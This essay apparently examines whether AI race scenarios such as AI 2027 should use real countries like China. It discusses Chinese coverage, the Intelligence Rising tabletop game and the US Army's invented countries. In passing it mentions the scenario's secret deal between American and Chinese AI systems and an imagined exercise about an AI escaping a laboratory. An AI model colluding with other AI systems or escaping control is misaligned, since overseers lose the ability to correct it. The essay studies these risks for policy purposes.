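Vance seems to have overlooked, or not believed, one part of AI 2027. He asked what China would do if the United States paused, but in the scenario China wants a treaty and American diplomats aren't interested. An invented rival probably wouldn't have helped him notice this, because an American vice president who reads about a race with an Asian superpower will think of China whatever the writer calls it.

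Because AI 2027 uses the real United States, Vance is also a character in it. The scenario calls him only "the Vice President", but readers can identify him because only one person holds that office. In the slowdown ending, the Vice President wins the 2028 election.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the group's proposal for a joint slowdown that each country can verify, deals directly with Vance's question. Rodriguez and Cox explain on the Effective Altruism Forum that the deal bans runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Axios quotes Thomas Larsen, who worked on both scenarios, as saying that development would then take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Both countries keep their real names, so a writer can use real names without telling a story about a race, and the actions the writer gives the countries matter more than the names.

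### Chinese readers

AI 2027 also has readers in China. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* counted more than 20 Chinese articles about it, compared with 13 about Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The survey covered four Western works on AI, and most of the articles in it had between 1,000 and 100,000 views.

Some Chinese articles about AI 2027 covered only the technology and left out China, DeepCent and the race. Others kept them, including one by a blogger who described the rivalry and the secret deal between the two countries' AI systems, then remarked that the endings felt as familiar as *The Matrix*. No Chinese scholar is known to have responded to the scenario's portrayal of China.

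Censorship could explain the omissions, or editors may have wanted to avoid trouble or thought their readers cared more about the technology. People who read only those articles would not learn that China asks for a treaty in the story. An invented country might have made it easier for Chinese editors to print the whole plot, but only if they could plausibly claim not to recognise the country.

### Intelligence Rising

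Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about an AI race in which all the countries and companies have their real names. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version for eight players. Two played China's president and defence minister, two played the American president and defence secretary, and four played the chief executives and heads of AI research at Tencent and Alphabet. In each turn, the players negotiated and then chose public and secret actions, and dice rolls determined whether their research succeeded.

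Real names are less unfair in a game than in a written forecast, because no single game is presented as the most likely future. Chinese spies might break into Alphabet in one game, and the American government and Microsoft might attack a secret project at Tencent in another. Someone who plays several times will see the same country behave both well and badly.

Acting out the roles may also produce better predictions than imagining them. Avin and colleagues cite research in which experts and novices were very bad at predicting decisions in a conflict when they only imagined themselves in someone else's position. Groups that acted out the roles and negotiated did much better. This is a reason to be careful with any scenario in which a few Western writers decide what China's leaders will do, although tabletop exercises also informed AI 2027.

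In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. They report that most players were from the United States and Europe, and that many were much more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. It wasn't clear that the more confident players were also more accurate. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

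Despite this discomfort, players portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. When China won the race, its players had often reduced the safety risks as far as they could. Players usually portrayed the companies as less responsible than either government. Gruetzemacher and colleagues live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as committed to Western values, but over the years they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement that let Western countries keep their independence.

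These games include the outcome missing from AI 2027, in which China builds the safer AI. Governments on both sides spied in them, and so did companies, which makes spying look less like a Chinese habit. But the games reflect what interested Westerners can imagine China doing, which may be quite different from what China would do.

The rules of the game probably also contributed to the facilitators' finding that China was more predictable. Every two turns, which represented four years, the American team faced an election decided partly by a dice roll, and a new president could abandon earlier agreements. The Chinese team faced no such event. The facilitators also made it harder for the American government to take over a company, for example by requiring a dice roll to represent opposition in Congress. These rules reflect real differences between the countries, but they also made it easier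 for the Chinese players to act consistently.

The study has other limits:

- Only three facilitators contributed their impressions. They had designed the game and also wrote the study.
- They had filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the rest depended on memory.
- Of the 35 games that took place in person, 21 were in Britain, 7 in the United States, 6 in continental Europe and 1 in Singapore. None was in China.
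- Groups heard about the game mostly by word of mouth, and many players worked in AI or were training to do so. They may have cared more about safety than real officials would.

Despite those limits, the games are a useful check on AI 2027's use of real countries. In AI 2027, China's leaders only talk about invading Taiwan, but in about a third of the most recent games, Chinese players sent troops to seize TSMC's factories, mainly to gain control of computing power. American players very rarely used the Defense Production Act, on which AI 2027's slowdown ending depends. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that by the time the government might have wanted to use it, the companies had become powerful enough to avoid it. Even though the law is real, a writer still has to guess whether a president would be willing to use it.

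Teams in the games also showed less caution than the slowdown ending depicts. When a team was about to deploy the most advanced AI, facilitators almost always offered the choice of waiting until it was safer, but no team waited.

### Why armies and teachers invent countries

The US Army trains its soldiers to fight invented countries. Many of its exercises use a shared setting called the Decisive Action Training Environment, which originally placed five invented countries in and around the Caucasus. Donovia covers Russian territory, Ariana replaces Iran, and the small state of Atropia has Azerbaijan's location and oil. A later version added Olvana, which takes China's place.

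The invented names let the US Army practise a war without officially announcing whom it expects to fight, though soldiers can see which real countries are meant. They also let trainers give Donovia whatever weapons and tactics a unit needs to practise against, including some that Russia doesn't have. When soldiers need to learn about one particular country's army, the US Army uses that country's real name, as in its 2021 manual on Chinese tactics.

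Teachers invent countries for somewhat different reasons. Rex Brynen, a political scientist at McGill University in Montreal, created a country called Brynania for his course on peacebuilding. For about a week, more than a hundred students played its government, rebel groups, aid agencies and foreign powers, exchanging thousands of emails as they tried to end a civil war. Because the war was fictional, students couldn't look up how it ended and copy the peace agreement. They also didn't have to play a side that had attacked their own families.

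Some of these reasons matter little for AI forecasts. Nobody can look up how the race to superhuman AI will end. Private forecasters can name China without causing the kind of diplomatic incident that an army would. A soldier can learn to cross a river under fire in Atropia and use the skill anywhere, but a forecaster wants to know what will happen in particular places. Details such as who controls the chips affect the forecast, so the writer can't change them freely.

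Inventing a country also takes a lot of work. The Army's description of its invented countries runs to hundreds of pages, because officers have to know about roads, tribes and electricity supplies before they can plan. An AI scenario would need an equally detailed account of invented chip factories, export rules and intelligence agencies, and readers would have to learn it before they could judge whether the plot was plausible.

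Brynen's students are a better guide to one possible use, an exercise in which American and Chinese officials practise handling an AI that has escaped from a laboratory. If China's government hid the escape in the exercise, the Chinese officials might feel obliged to defend their country, and the Americans might do the same if their own government hid it. With two invented countries, each group could play either side and criticise its decisions freely. Everyone would also start with the same briefing, so American players would not have the advantage of knowing one government better than the other. No one appears to have tried this with AI, and the officials would still have to work out afterwards which of their decisions would make sense given the real countries' chips and laws.
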